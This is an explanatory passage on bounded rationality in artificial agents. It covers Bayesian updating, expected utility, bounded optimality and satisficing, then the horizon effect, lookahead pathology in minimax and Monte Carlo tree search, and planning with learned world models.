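# Approximation shortcuts in bounded agents: rational behaviour or systematic bias in artificial decision-makers

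## What an ideal decision-maker would compute, and why real ones take shortcuts

In the standard account from decision theory, an ideal agent assigns a probability to every claim that bears on its choices, revises those probabilities correctly when evidence arrives, and takes the act with the best prospects. No person or machine can do this in general, because the amount of calculation grows too fast as problems get larger. People, game programs, robots and language models are all bounded agents, with limited time, memory or computing power, so they rely on shortcuts that require less calculation. They look a few steps ahead and guess at the rest, draw a handful of samples, hold simpler beliefs than the evidence supports, or stop early.

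Researchers have long disputed whether such shortcuts produce good decisions or predictable errors. The entry *Bounded Rationality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the term to Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s wanted economists to study agents with the information and computing power that real organisms have. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later catalogued ways in which human judgment departs from probability theory, and Gerd Gigerenzer, also a psychologist, replied that some of those departures improve judgment. The question is also unsettled in artificial intelligence, where Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found no unified definition of a rational agent in their survey, *(Ir)rationality in AI*.

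### The ideal: conditionalization and expected utility

The ideal agent follows one rule for belief and one for action. The rule for belief is conditionalization: on learning some evidence E, and nothing else, the agent's new probability for a hypothesis H should equal its old probability for H given E. Bayes' rule supplies the number:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)}$$

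P(H) on the right is the prior, the probability before the evidence. The result is the posterior.

The rule for action is to maximise expected utility. The agent lists the states s that the world might be in, weights the utility of doing act a in each state by the probability of that state, and adds up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a, s)$$

An ideal decision-maker chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule its best-known defence in 1944. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Roughly, the agent can rank any two prospects, its rankings contain no cycles, it treats no outcome as infinitely better than another, and it does not change its ranking of two prospects when each is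 mixed with the same third one at the same odds.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a fault in 1% of its shifts. An alarm sounds in 90% of the shifts with a fault and in 9% of the shifts without one. Out of 10,000 shifts, the alarm sounds in 90 of the 100 with a fault and in 891 of the 9,900 without one. That makes 981 alarms, 90 of them in shifts with a fault, so the posterior probability of a fault after an alarm is 90/981, or about 9.2%.

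Kahneman and Tversky gave several hundred subjects a problem in which 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in an accident as blue. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.41 that the cab was blue, but the typical answer was 0.8. The subjects had in effect ignored the prior, the 15% share of blue cabs, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that some critics think the experimenters misread what the problem asks.

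The better choice also depends on costs. A repair costs 10, whether or not it was needed, and a shift with an ignored fault costs 150. Without alarm information, the expected cost of carrying on is 0.01 × 150 = 1.5, far less than a repair. After an alarm, it rises to 0.092 × 150, or about 13.8, so repairing is better. Repairing is the better choice whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 10/150, or about 6.7%.

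About ten in eleven of these repairs will be unnecessary. They are still the right choices, because the ideal agent has to make the best use of its evidence but need not know the truth. A robot that never repairs loses 1.5 a shift on average, while one that repairs at every alarm loses about 1.13 (0.98 in repairs and 0.15 in faults that set off no alarm), so the alarm is worth about 0.37 a shift.

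### Why exact computation fails

The robot had one unknown with two possible values. Wolfgang Schwarz's philosophy textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers 50 propositions that are logically independent, meaning that any combination of true and false among them is possible. Fifty probabilities are not enough, because the probabilities of A and B do not determine the probability of "A and B". In general the robot needs a probability for every complete combination, or "possible world", and there are 2^50 (1,125,899,906,842,624) of those. Storing utilities as well doubles the table to more than two quadrillion entries. Every new piece of evidence can change all the probabilities in the table, and every expected utility is a sum over it. Fifty is also a tiny number of propositions to have opinions about, and each additional one doubles the table again.

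Even the far more modest task of checking a set of beliefs for contradictions can be infeasible. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered doing this by going through every combination of truth values. For 140 independent beliefs, there are 2^140 combinations. According to *Resource Bounded Agents* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all.

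Chess shows the gap between ideal and real decision-makers clearly because nothing in the game is hidden. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. As Schwarz points out, the result between two ideal players would therefore be settled before the first move. Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a program built to calculate the right chess move might take 10^50 times too long.

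An agent that obeys the probability axioms is already certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. Offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds, it would answer "181 and 457" at once. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, pointed out in 1967 that a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for this cost, but suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

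An agent can choose well without doing sums, because the expected-utility rule specifies which act to choose but not how to arrive at it. A person who brushes their teeth out of habit may be taking the best available act every morning without calculating anything, and Schwarz suggests that habits, plans and rules of thumb can be efficient ways of maximising expected utility. But habits can also be bad. Real agents can't follow the ideal as a procedure, and it remains an open question how close a given shortcut comes to its results.

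### The usual simplifications

Designers of artificial agents mostly begin by assuming that the world, or what the agent wants from it, has a simple structure.

- The agent can store utilities only for what it cares about, so that a robot concerned with 20 of the 50 propositions needs 2^20 values, about a million.
- If those 20 concerns contribute to the total separately, without affecting each other's value, 40 numbers will do.
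- A bell curve can stand in for a long table of probabilities, for instance about the distance to the next charging station, and two numbers fix the curve.
- Bayesian networks exploit conditional independence: an open window suggests that there are people in the street, but to a robot that already knows the day is warm it may be no further evidence.
- The Markov assumption makes each state of the world depend only on the state just before it, which for ten-step histories with 100 possible states replaces 10^20 probabilities with about 90,000.
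- The value of a whole history becomes a sum of the values of its states, with later states counting for less by a fixed factor.
- The agent ignores the distant future and maximises utility over the next few steps only.

Often even this leaves too much to compute. Programs then approximate the answer, although approximation with a guaranteed accuracy can itself be intractable.

Each item on the list can go wrong in a different way. Suppose the warehouse robot has two alarms and treats them as independent, although both run off the same sensor. When both sound, it will put the probability of a fault at 50%. The correct figure is still 9.2%, because the second alarm added no information. The robot will overestimate the probability every time both alarms sound.

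In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) argued that a decision-maker can look for the optimum in a simplified world or for a satisfactory answer in a more realistic one, and that neither approach is always better. He had worked on an example of the first approach, a factory that must plan production against uncertain orders. If all the costs are quadratic (they grow with the square of the deviation from some target), the best plan follows from a simple linear formula, and the planner needs only the average forecast instead of the full range of probabilities. That plan is optimal under the simplified costs but at best good enough in the actual factory.

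### Bias and noise

When a shortcut misses the ideal answer, the error can be bias or noise, and the difference matters a great deal. Bias, or systematic error, recurs in a predictable direction or situation, while noise varies from one occasion to the next and averages out over many.

In the earlier alarm example, the correct posterior is 9.2%, and a repair is worthwhile if the posterior exceeds 6.7%. Two programs estimate the posterior after each of five alarms.

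| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (%) | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 16, 4, 15, 9 |
| Average estimate (%) | 5 | 9.2 |
| Bias squared | 17.6 | 0 |
| Variance (noise) | 0 | 31.8 |
| Mean squared error | 17.6 | 31.8 |
| Correct decisions | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Decision from the average | carry on (wrong) | repair (right) |

Program A has the lower mean squared error, which is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. But A is useless for deciding what to do, because its small error always puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, and repeated runs don't correct it. Program B is erratic, but averaging several of its runs gives the right answer.

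Language models show the same pattern. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of several 2025 models into bias and variance by asking each model the same question many times. In one test they collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of a set of hard science questions, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias did not change. They note that averaging has a practical limit, because a system acting in the world can rarely retry an action, so noise in its actions may do lasting damage.

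Whether an error counts as bias also depends on what one averages over. Suppose a program overestimates the risk of a fault by three points in cold weather and underestimates it by three points in hot weather. Its average error over a year might be zero, but anyone who knows the temperature can still predict each mistake, so the mistakes are bias rather than noise.

Statisticians use "bias" as a neutral term. With little data, a rule that errs consistently in one direction can have a lower total error than an unbiased rule whose estimates vary widely from sample to sample. This is much of Gigerenzer's case for simple rules of thumb. So finding a bias in a shortcut does not show that the agent should have used a different one.

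### Three standards for judging a shortcut

The most obvious test of a shortcut is whether it leads to the same choice the ideal agent would make. A shortcut can pass this test for years despite producing inaccurate beliefs, then fail it when a price changes. Suppose a robot ignores the 1% prior and in effect treats a fault as an even chance before the alarm sounds. After an alarm, it will put the probability of a fault at 91% instead of 9.2%. Both figures are above the 6.7% threshold for repair, so it repairs, as the ideal agent would. If the price of a repair rises to 20, the threshold rises to 13.3%, and the ideal agent carries on without repairing while the robot still repairs.

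A decision-maker can match the ideal choice and still be right less often than one that doesn't. A robot that never diagnoses a fault is right in 99% of shifts. One that trusts the alarm is right in only 91%, but it loses less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from banking, where a program that passes every card payment as legitimate is more than 97% accurate but catches no fraud.

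Internal coherence is a different kind of test, which requires an agent's beliefs and preferences to fit together, whatever the world is like. A robot that gives "fault" a probability of 0.9 and "no fault" a probability of 0.4 is incoherent, and the problem is usually shown with a pair of bets. The robot would pay 0.90 for a ticket worth 1 if there is a fault and 0.40 for a ticket worth 1 if there is none. Together the tickets cost 1.30 and return exactly 1, so the robot loses 0.30 whether or not there is a fault. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* uses the name "Standard Picture" for the view that rationality consists entirely of such requirements. It objects that this view makes the same demands of every agent, including toddlers and toads, however different their minds.

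A coherent agent can also make terrible decisions. Suppose the robot assigns a prior probability of zero to a fault. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, so the posterior stays at zero however many alarms sound. This robot conditionalizes flawlessly but never repairs anything, while the incoherent robot with the two bets gets the repair right. There may also be a trade-off between coherence and accuracy. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that bounded agents often have to give up some accuracy to gain coherence, much as they give up accuracy to save effort.

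Bounded optimality starts from the machine. Russell and Subramanian first write down perfect rationality as a choice among all possible agent functions f, where an agent function is any mapping from what the agent has perceived so far to what it does next:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

V is the expected value of the resulting behaviour across a set of environments **E**. Nothing in this definition mentions a computer, and in most environments no computer can produce the optimal function in time. Their replacement restricts the choice to the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs that a particular machine M can run. The designer looks for a program l* in that set for which

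$$V(l^*, M, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every } l \in \mathcal{L}_M$$

A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run in the same environments. Time spent thinking needs no separate penalty, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that searches to the end of the game for the perfect move will lose on time, which lowers its value. Some program always meets the standard, because a machine can hold only finitely many programs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

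For simpler tasks, Russell and Subramanian could prove which program is best. They considered a machine that reads addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The machine has several recognition procedures, some quick and crude, others slow and accurate. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the payoff by c, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time.

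An unpredictable deadline makes the problem harder. Suppose an agent has three procedures with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds. Running them from quickest to slowest has an expected value of 0.25. Starting with the best procedure yields 0.21, because it finishes in time in only three cases out of ten.

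The statistician I. J. Good's "type II rationality" is an older idea that sounds much like bounded optimality. Good distinguished it from ordinary rationality and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." On Russell and Subramanian's reading, which they admit may not be the only one, Good's agent picks the best course of deliberation for each decision as it comes up. In chess, it would pick the best set of positions to examine before each move. But working out which positions those are may be harder than choosing the move, and also takes time. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by having the designer select one program for all the decisions the machine will face. The two ideas coincide only for an agent built to make a single decision in a single situation.

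Satisficing, Simon's idea, is a procedure and not a standard of optimality. The agent sets an aspiration level, searches through its options, and takes the first one that reaches that level. A robot that needs power might accept the first charging station within 50 metres. In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce, and the agent never has to estimate what resources further search would use or what it would gain. This makes satisficing attractive as a procedure but weak as a standard, because the definition gives no way to tell whether 50 metres was a sensible level or whether another search method would have done better. A satisficing program may be bounded-optimal for some machine, but this needs a separate argument.

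Psychologists have taken up an idea closely related to bounded optimality. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) call a mind resource-rational if it makes the best trade-off between the quality of its decisions and the computation they require. Critics dispute how many human errors this can excuse.

The same behaviour can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose that detecting the alarm over the warehouse noise takes processing time, and the resulting slowdown causes a loss of 0.50 a shift. Acting on the alarm saves only 0.37. If the robot can only process the alarm every shift or not at all, its best program ignores the alarm and never repairs. The robot's beliefs are coherent, at a steady 1%, and its program is bounded-optimal. But it predictably leaves every fault unrepaired, including the nine in ten that an ideal agent with free computation would have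 caught. If a faster chip reduces the loss from processing to 0.10 and the robot behaves exactly as before, it is no longer bounded-optimal. Whether the robot is rational or biased therefore depends on the standard applied and the machine it runs on.

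## Looking only a few moves ahead in games

Board games are the oldest testing ground for truncated lookahead, in which an agent follows the consequences of its options for a fixed number of steps and estimates the value of what comes after. In chess or draughts, a program's bad moves come from its calculation, not from missing information. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) describes the basic method. The program builds a tree of possible continuations, estimates the value of the positions where the tree stops, works those values back to the current position, and plays the move with the best result. With unlimited computing power, the tree would cover the rest of the game, and the method would give Zermelo's perfect play.

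### Minimax on a small tree

Minimax works backwards from the values of the last positions examined, assuming that the opponent always plays the strongest reply. One player, Max, wants high values and the other, Min, wants low ones. Suppose Max can play A or B, Min has two replies to each, and the program looks no further. It applies its evaluation function to the four resulting positions. In chess, this function might count the pieces and add something for a safe king.

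| Max's move | Estimate after Min's first reply | Estimate after Min's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Min would answer A with the first reply and B with the second, so Max plays B. The 8 doesn't matter, because Min can avoid it. A one-move search would have applied the evaluation function right after A and B. If the function had returned 7 for A and 4 for B, the program would have played A. Deeper searches repeat this operation, taking the highest value wherever Max is to move and the lowest wherever Min is.

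The computation required grows exponentially with search depth. If every position offers 30 moves, a search of two plies (a ply is one move by one player) ends in 900 positions, one of four plies in 810,000, and one of six in 729 million. A refinement called alpha-beta skips branches that cannot affect the result. If move B is worth 5 and one reply to move A leads to 3, the program can ignore any other reply to A, since A is worth at most 3. This allows a somewhat deeper search, but the growth remains exponential.

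So the search has to stop early, and its result depends heavily on the evaluation function. This function must summarise everything below the stopping point in a single number, which *Research Re* (2024) points out is much harder than recognising a finished game as won or lost. Minimax then treats these numbers as if they were exact. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, objects that this computes the minimax of estimates, when the player needs an estimate of the minimax value. The two can differ, and Abramson calls confusing them "a cardinal sin of statistics", although programs that do so still play very good chess.

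### The horizon effect

Stopping a search at a fixed depth can make a program mistake a delayed loss for an avoided one. *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), the notes for a UC Irvine class on game programs, describes a chess program that searches seven plies and has a knight trapped in the corner. The opponent can capture the knight within those seven plies. But if the program first gives up a pawn elsewhere, the opponent has to spend time taking it, and the capture of the knight moves past the end of the search. The search now shows the loss of a pawn instead of a knight, so the program gives up the pawn and then loses the knight as well.

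Berliner (1973) named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and traced it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search. Anything the evaluation function cannot detect in the position where the search stops has no effect on the choice of move.

The usual fix is to end the search only in quiet positions. Suppose that the last move of a line is a queen taking a defended rook. A count of the pieces then favours the side that took the rook, although it is about to lose its queen. A quiescence search, which Etzioni and Parks describe in *Chess*, follows unsettled moves past the fixed depth until the position is quiet, and only then applies the evaluation function. Here it would find the recapture and reject the line.

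Quiescence search removes the crudest errors but leaves others, because it has to be selective. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, works through a position in which a program searches three plies and then examines only captures. Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop on the edge of the board. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* says that any human player sees at once that the bishop is lost. The program first considers retreating the bishop. Black advances a pawn to shut it in, White makes some other move, and the capture search correctly finds that the bishop is lost.

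The program then tries pushing a central pawn to attack a knight. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats, and the three plies are used up. The capture search finds no way to win the bishop, because the move that traps it is a quiet pawn advance, not a capture. So the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn the threat is still there, and the program chooses to exchange a rook for a less valuable bishop for the same reason. Berliner had watched programs continue like this for five or six moves, until a winning position had become hopeless.

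Programmers had already tried extending the most promising line by another two plies to check that its advantage lasts. Berliner argued that this catches threats that take one move to carry out but misses those that take two, so moving the horizon does not solve the problem. He proposed using the same rules for the main search and the quiescence search, so that a problem cannot slip from one into the other. Another option is to add chess knowledge, though each added rule covers only one kind of position. UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) describes an eight-ply program that gives up pawns to postpone the loss of a bishop, and would stop doing so if its evaluation function recognised the bishop as trapped. Almost twenty years after Berliner's paper, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still described the horizon effect as an unresolved defect of chess programs, in an encyclopedia article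 that the Chess Programming Wiki quotes.

Berliner also described the opposite error, in which a program takes a small gain because a larger one lies beyond its search depth. In one of his endgames, White can push a pawn at once and win a knight for it. If White first makes two bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, the pawn becomes a queen and Black cannot give up the knight for it. A three-ply search finds only the smaller gain, so the program pushes the pawn at once.

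Both errors are biases rather than noise. The program makes the same mistake each time it runs from the same position, and an observer can predict that mistakes will occur wherever a loss is unavoidable but can be delayed, or wherever a gain would be larger if the program waited. Comparing more lines at the same depth doesn't help, because it gives the program more ways to push the loss past the horizon, and the program picks whichever looks least damaging.

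### Deeper searches that choose worse

Searching deeper can lead to worse choices of move, even though the horizon effect suggests that it should reduce the harm, if not remove it. Until about 1980, nearly everyone in the field expected deeper search to help, and the most successful chess programs searched as deeply as they could, even if that meant using a faster and less accurate evaluation function. Nau then proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, for an infinite class of artificial game trees, searching deeper makes the choice of move increasingly random unless the search reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

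In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) found that the behaviour already proved for abstract trees also occurs in a playable game, which Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board starts with a 1 or a 0 placed at random on every square. The first player divides the board in half vertically and discards one half, the second player divides the remainder in half horizontally and does the same, and they alternate until one square is left. The player who moved last, called Max, wins if that square holds a 1, and the other player, Min, wins if it holds a 0. Nau gave each square a 1 with probability 0.382, because on a large board any higher probability almost guarantees a forced win for Max, and any lower one almost guarantees a forced win for Min.

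The obvious evaluation function counts the 1s on the remaining board. A board with more 1s is more likely to be a win for Max, and the count becomes a much more accurate guide as the game goes on. Nau looked at positions where one of the two available moves wins and the other loses, so choosing at random would be right half the time. A program that searches one move ahead chooses correctly 58.8% of the time with 15 moves left, 67.5% with 10 left and 84.9% with 5 left. A deeper search therefore uses much better estimates than a shallow one.

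With 15 moves left, searching deeper still reduces accuracy, from 58.8% for a one-move search to 53.8% for a ten-move search. Accuracy rises slightly at 11 and 12 moves, then falls to 50.1% at 13, which is close to chance. A 14-move search is exact because the number of 1s determines the winner when only one move is left.

This happens because minimax erases the differences between positions. A program that searches 12 moves ahead with 14 left stops at boards of four squares. About 49% of these boards contain at least two 1s, and about 16% contain at least three. As values move up the tree, Max picks the higher of two values and Min the lower of two, and each pair of levels pushes the first percentage towards 100 and the second towards 0. After 11 levels, more than 99% of positions have a value of exactly two, whether they are won or lost. The program's two moves then have the same value,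 so it has to pick one at random. Nau's theorem for the abstract trees rests on the same mechanism.

Nau then created an "incremental" version of the game with the same moves, winning rule and evaluation function. He assigned +1 or −1 at random to every move in the game tree, and a final square received a 1 if the numbers on the path to it added up to more than zero. Neighbouring positions in this version share almost all of the path leading to them, so their values tend to be similar, and a strong position mostly leads to other strong positions. In the original game, the two halves of a board are unrelated.

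The table gives the percentage of correct choices with 14 moves left. The incremental figures come from simulations of 3,200 games.

| Moves searched | Original game (%) | Incremental game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1 | 87.7 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 91.8 |
| 6 | 57.0 | 94.6 |
| 9 | 55.6 | 96.6 |
| 12 | 50.1 | 98.1 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 |

In the incremental game, a deep search samples many descendants of a position, and most of them give the same indication of its strength. A single misleading estimate has less effect because the player who benefits from it usually had other good options nearby. Nau suggested that chess and draughts resemble the incremental game, since a single move changes little on the board, and that this is one reason deeper search helps in those games.

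### Which games are affected

Pearl's alternative explanation was that real games contain many early endings, which he called traps, such as a checkmate in the middle of the board. A search that reaches a trap gets an exact value instead of an estimate. The board-splitting game has no traps because every line of play is equally long. Abramson tested the idea by teaching the evaluation function to recognise a few patterns that decide the game early, such as a complete row of 1s, which Max can always preserve. In matches of 100 random games for each setting, deeper search worsened play with the plain count of 1s on some of the larger boards. In those cases, it never worsened play with the improved function. A better evaluation function can therefore remove the problem even when the structure of the game stays the same.

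Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought together the competing explanations and found pathology in real games, namely two chess endgames, a modified form of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarise the 2010 paper's account as three factors: many available moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function that returns only a few distinct values.

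All three fit the mechanism in the board-splitting game. A coarse evaluation function produces ties. Without local similarity, a position's descendants carry little information about the position itself. With more moves to choose from, each step of minimax takes the most extreme of a larger set of estimates, and that estimate is more likely to be badly wrong. Something similar happens when language models search through partial answers. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wider search with an unreliable scoring function can lower the quality of the result.

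In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko set 1,000 pathfinding problems on five maps from a commercial role-playing game and varied the search depth from one step to ten. In 92.8% of the problems, at least one increase in depth made the route longer, though each problem had nine chances for this to happen. When they tested single decisions from squares all over the maps, a deeper search led to a worse decision at only 3.9% of the squares.

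Most of the reversals came from how the program used its searches. It searched again only after reaching the edge of the area it had already searched, so searching deeper meant planning less often. It also corrected its distance estimates as it moved, and these corrections helped more when the searches were shallow. When the program searched after every step, the share of problems with a reversal fell from 92.8% to 39.8%.

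An apparent pathology can also result from a shortage of computing time. *Depth or Description?* (2026) studied a program that decides which questions to ask before classifying something. With the same computing budget, the program classified 99.5% of cases correctly when it looked two steps ahead and only 61.5% when it looked three steps ahead. The three-step search never finished examining even one of its options, so it fell back on a default choice. Iterative deepening fixed this by completing a one-step search, then a two-step search and so on, and keeping the last finished answer. The three-step program then matched the two-step one.

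Reports from games with hidden information are mixed. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022), which describes a program for Pokémon battles, judges that game to be pathological because each additional turn of lookahead adds new guesses about the opponent to earlier ones. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) measured the effect of search in a newer program for competitive Pokémon. Widening the search alone made play worse. Play improved with changes that raised the share of searches reaching three turns or more from 18% to 56%, together with a more thorough analysis of each position, but computing time rose to four to six times its previous level. Deeper search can evidently improve play in this game too, if the program also has time to analyse the positions it reaches.

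### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax searches every line of play to the same depth, while Monte Carlo tree search explores promising lines more deeply. In its original form, Monte Carlo tree search needs no evaluation function, because it can estimate the value of a position by playing random games from it. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) credits it with the first promising results in Go. DeepMind later combined it with neural networks in AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

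The program builds the tree one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it descends through the tree, and at each position s it follows the move a with the highest score

$$\bar{Q}(a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(a)}}$$

where Q̄(a) is the average result of the move so far for the player whose turn it is, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and n(s) is the number of visits to s. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and estimates its value, by random play or with an evaluation function. It then adds this result to the average of every position along the path. When the time is up, it plays the move with the best average.

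Suppose the program has tried one move 60 times with an average result of 0.6 and another 40 times with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, their scores are 0.88 and 0.84, so the program explores the first move further. With c = 2, the scores are 1.15 and 1.18, so it explores the second instead. Raising c therefore spreads the search more evenly across moves, while lowering it concentrates the search on the move with the best average so far.

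The best-known version of the method is UCT, which uses the formula above. Its inventors proved that it finds the best move if it runs long enough, though later work showed that this can take extremely long. Neither result rules out that its choices get worse before they get better. Nguyen and Ramanujan investigated this with artificial games in which every position is either won or lost. When the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, no move is a mistake, and at 1, every winning position has only one right move.

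They proved that at a critical rate of 1, a search of N positions becomes pathological if

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

even if the program knows the true value of every position it visits. This condition is extreme. For a search of only 100 positions it requires c to be at least 330, while the textbook value is about 1.4. With so large a bonus, the program ignores its results and explores all moves equally.

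The proof depends on the averaging. Suppose each position offers two moves, one right and one wrong. One move after the right choice, all possible positions are still winning for the player, against 50% after the wrong choice. After three moves the figures are 75% and 62.5%, and after five they are 68.8% and 65.6%. As the tree deepens, most of its positions lie at the bottom, where the two branches look almost the same, and the averages no longer separate the good move from the bad one. Minimax with true values would not have this problem, because it ignores positions that a competent opponent would never allow.

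Nguyen and Ramanujan also tested less extreme cases, generating 500 games for each setting and comparing accuracy after 10 rounds of search with accuracy after up to 100,000. To make the estimates realistic, they drew them from the distribution of scores that Stockfish, a leading chess program, gives to winning and losing positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse choices for every value of c and every number of moves they tried. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many available moves and a large c, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax also got worse with more search, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. But Monte Carlo tree search showed little or no pathology in Pearl's board-splitting game, where minimax does badly, so a game that causes pathology in one kind of lookahead may not cause it in another.

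To test whether real games have such high critical rates, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled about 20,000 chess positions for each of several conditions and estimated their true values with 20-ply Stockfish searches. In 40–50% of the positions, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed the outcome. Later in the game, positions had critical rates either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Chess programs keep improving with more search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) held a neural network fixed and varied only the size of its tree search. Against the same opponent, its score rose from 0.318 with 200 visits per move to 0.748 with 1,600. Over most of that range, each doubling of visits added about 81 points on the Elo rating scale, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61%. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found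 that language models that examine more continuations while reasoning about a game also tend to win more often.

A high critical rate is thus not enough to make search harmful. One likely reason is that in the artificial games each position gets a fresh estimate, based only on whether it is won or lost. In chess, a position that contains a blunder usually has visible features, such as an undefended piece, that persist for several moves and affect the estimates of all the positions that follow. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise plotting decision quality against the amount of search before relying on the method in a new setting.

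### A guarantee that improves with depth

These findings seem to contradict a standard result about planning, in which the worst possible loss shrinks as the horizon grows. The result applies to a single agent that collects rewards over time and discounts later ones, so that a reward counts γ times as much for each step of delay, with γ below 1. The agent searches k steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan, and searches again. Let ε be the largest error that its evaluation function makes in any state. Compared with an ideal agent, its total loss is at most

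$$\frac{2\gamma^k\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives the bound for a single step, k = 1, and a short argument extends it to the general case. An error of ε in the value estimated at the end of a k-step plan shifts the plan's value by at most γ^k ε, because the agent discounts it k times. In the worst case, the agent undervalues the best plan by this amount and overvalues another by the same amount, so one decision can lose at most 2γ^k ε. If the agent repeats such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most 2γ^k ε/(1 − γ). The argument assumes that the agent correctly predicts what its actions will do, which is often false outside games.

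With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is 18 for one step of lookahead, about 11.8 for five and about 7 for ten.

But searching deeper can increase the actual loss even as the bound on it falls. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths with no rewards or further choices for the first two steps. The states at the end of those steps are worth 10 on the left path and 9 on the right, so with a discount of 0.9 per step, the states one step from the start are worth 9 and 8.1. Suppose also that the evaluation function is exact one step ahead, but two steps ahead it undervalues the left state by 1 and overvalues the right state by 1. A one-step search goes left and loses nothing. A two-step search sees values of 9 on the left and 10 on the right, so it goes right and loses 0.81, although the bound has fallen from 18 to 16.2.

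The bound improves with depth only because of discounting. Looking further ahead moves the errors in the estimates to a time the agent cares less about, without making the estimates more accurate. Chess and Pearl's game usually have no discounting, because a win in forty moves is worth as much as a win in two. γ is then 1, so errors pass up the tree at full size, and the formula divides by zero and gives no bound at any depth. Nau's program could therefore get worse with every added move of lookahead without violating the theorem.

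## Planning ahead with an inaccurate model of the world

A chess program can predict exactly what each of its moves will do, but a robot usually has to learn the effects of its actions from experience, and some of what it learns will be wrong. The guarantee at the end of the last section, which improves with every added step of lookahead, holds only if the predictions are correct. When they come from a learned model, planning further ahead takes in more of the consequences but also more of the model's errors. An agent can then do better by planning over a shorter period than the one its goal covers.

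### Learned models and effective horizons

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states and a set of actions. Each action in each state brings a reward, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the agent wants the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

The simplest way to learn a model is to count outcomes. If turning left has led to a blocked aisle in three of ten attempts, the agent puts the probability at 30%. It then computes the best policy as if all its estimates were exact, a method called certainty equivalence.

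How far ahead the agent plans depends on the discount factor γ from the last section. The weights on successive rewards, 1, γ, γ², …, add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, and at γ = 0.9 about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. Tree-search programs often make the horizon a sharp cut-off by searching only to a depth of 1/(1 − γ).

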